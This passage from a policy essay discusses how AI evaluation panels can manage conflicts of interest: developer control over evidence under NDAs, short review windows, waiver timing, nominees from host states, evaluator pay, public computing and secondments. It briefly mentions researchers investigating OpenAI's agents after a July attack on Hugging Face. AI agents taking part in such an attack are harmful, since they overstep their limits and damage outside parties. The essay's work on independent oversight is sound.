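Developers also control the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies give evaluators access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. The terms can restrict what evaluators see and what they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted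 material.

OpenAI's assessors also face limits on what they can publish and how they can talk to employees. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the assessors, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to talk to staff it has not pre-approved.

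This secrecy makes former employees more valuable to a panel as witnesses, though not as voters, because they know which records ought to exist. It also makes experts with ties to rivals harder to use, since a developer that fears helping its competitors won't want their shareholders to read its training logs. The panel may have to question these experts on general methods and keep them away from the confidential file. Because the public can't see that file, the panel should follow METR's example and identify the conclusions that depend on it.

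Decisions about AI may also have to come much faster. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would share a model up to 30 days before release. By contrast, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic provided internal data for METR's study over about 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the July attack on Hugging Face had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered worse than their own.

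If a panel with a 30-day window meets on day 25 and must give 15 days' notice, it has to publish every waiver by day 10, which leaves little time for a serious search for substitutes. An AI body should not copy the FDA's exception for interests that the agency discovers less than 30 days before a meeting, because in a 30-day review that exception could cover almost every waiver. An AI body would do better to clear its experts and search for substitutes before a developer submits anything, and to allow a shorter notice period, perhaps five days, only for ties that arise later.

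### When several governments run the body

An intergovernmental agency also has to consider who nominated each expert. A state that hosts a frontier developer gains tax revenue, jobs and perhaps military advantages when the developer succeeds, so a nominee who depends on that state has a reason to favour the developer.

The European Commission's rules for the EU panel offer partial protection against national bias. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no EU country may have more than three of its nationals on the panel. But the first rule relies on members keeping a promise, and the second doesn't stop a member from working on a case about a developer from their own country.

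Excluding all nominees from states that host AI developers would remove many of the people who have worked most closely with frontier models, and those states might then ignore the agency. These nominees could instead take full part in general reports. When a report covers a single model, the nominee from the developer's host state could speak but not vote or write the draft. The agency would also have to consider nominees from states that host the developer's rivals, since those rivals may gain from a delay. No host state should help decide on a waiver for its own nominee.

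In the 11-member example, suppose the two untied members who voted for release were both nominees of the developer's host state. Leaving out the members with industry ties would change the count from 4–2 to 2–2, and leaving out the host state's nominees as well would change it to 0–2. An agency could produce almost any result by leaving out enough people afterward, so it should decide before the vote which groups it will leave out of the second count.

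An agency that published its members' ties and its reasons for accepting them would not have to explain them for the first time in response to a journalist. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest on its AI panel after Ahmed's report about its links to donors.

### Enlarging the independent pool

Every waiver in this procedure depends on a failed search, so the long-run remedy is to make searches succeed more often. The obvious first step is better pay. Nguyen and colleagues propose stable careers and scholarships for service, in which a government pays for someone's training in return for years of work. They take the model from the intelligence agencies, which face the same competition from private employers. As an illustration with invented salaries, 30 evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $12 million a year, more than the audit institute AVERI has raised in total. A regulator would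 also have to pay people enough to accept a period in which they couldn't join a developer they had evaluated.

Public computing would reduce evaluators' reliance on AI companies for computing, which higher salaries don't address. METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, but NDTV reports that AI companies give it model access and tokens, the units used to measure model use. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Publicly funded computing could replace some of that support, but not access to unreleased models, which only the developers have. Nguyen and colleagues propose covering multiyear funding and model access in the same agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

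Changing who pays evaluators could remove some conflicts without training anyone. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The evaluator in the example might then need no waiver, because her employer's fee would no longer come from the developer under review. She would still depend on developers as a group, so the fund would help less when a panel writes a standard for all of them. Nguyen and colleagues would pay for standards with neutral money and use industry's contributions for shared testing tools. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would have their own capital at stake when assessing the risks.

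Secondments could be the fastest way to produce people with inside knowledge. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. A regulator could send its own staff or university researchers on similar placements and keep paying their salaries. They would come back knowing how a developer trains and monitors its models, without having owned its shares or been paid by it. But they would learn only what the company let them see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

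Developers could also lend engineers to the regulator. Those engineers would still work for the companies under review, so they should help build the shared tools that Nguyen and colleagues describe and take no part in judging particular models.

An oversight body can use its waiver records to decide which skills to fund first. If it grants three waivers in a year to people who can check a developer's monitoring because it searched for a substitute each time and found none, it should start with training and placements in that skill.
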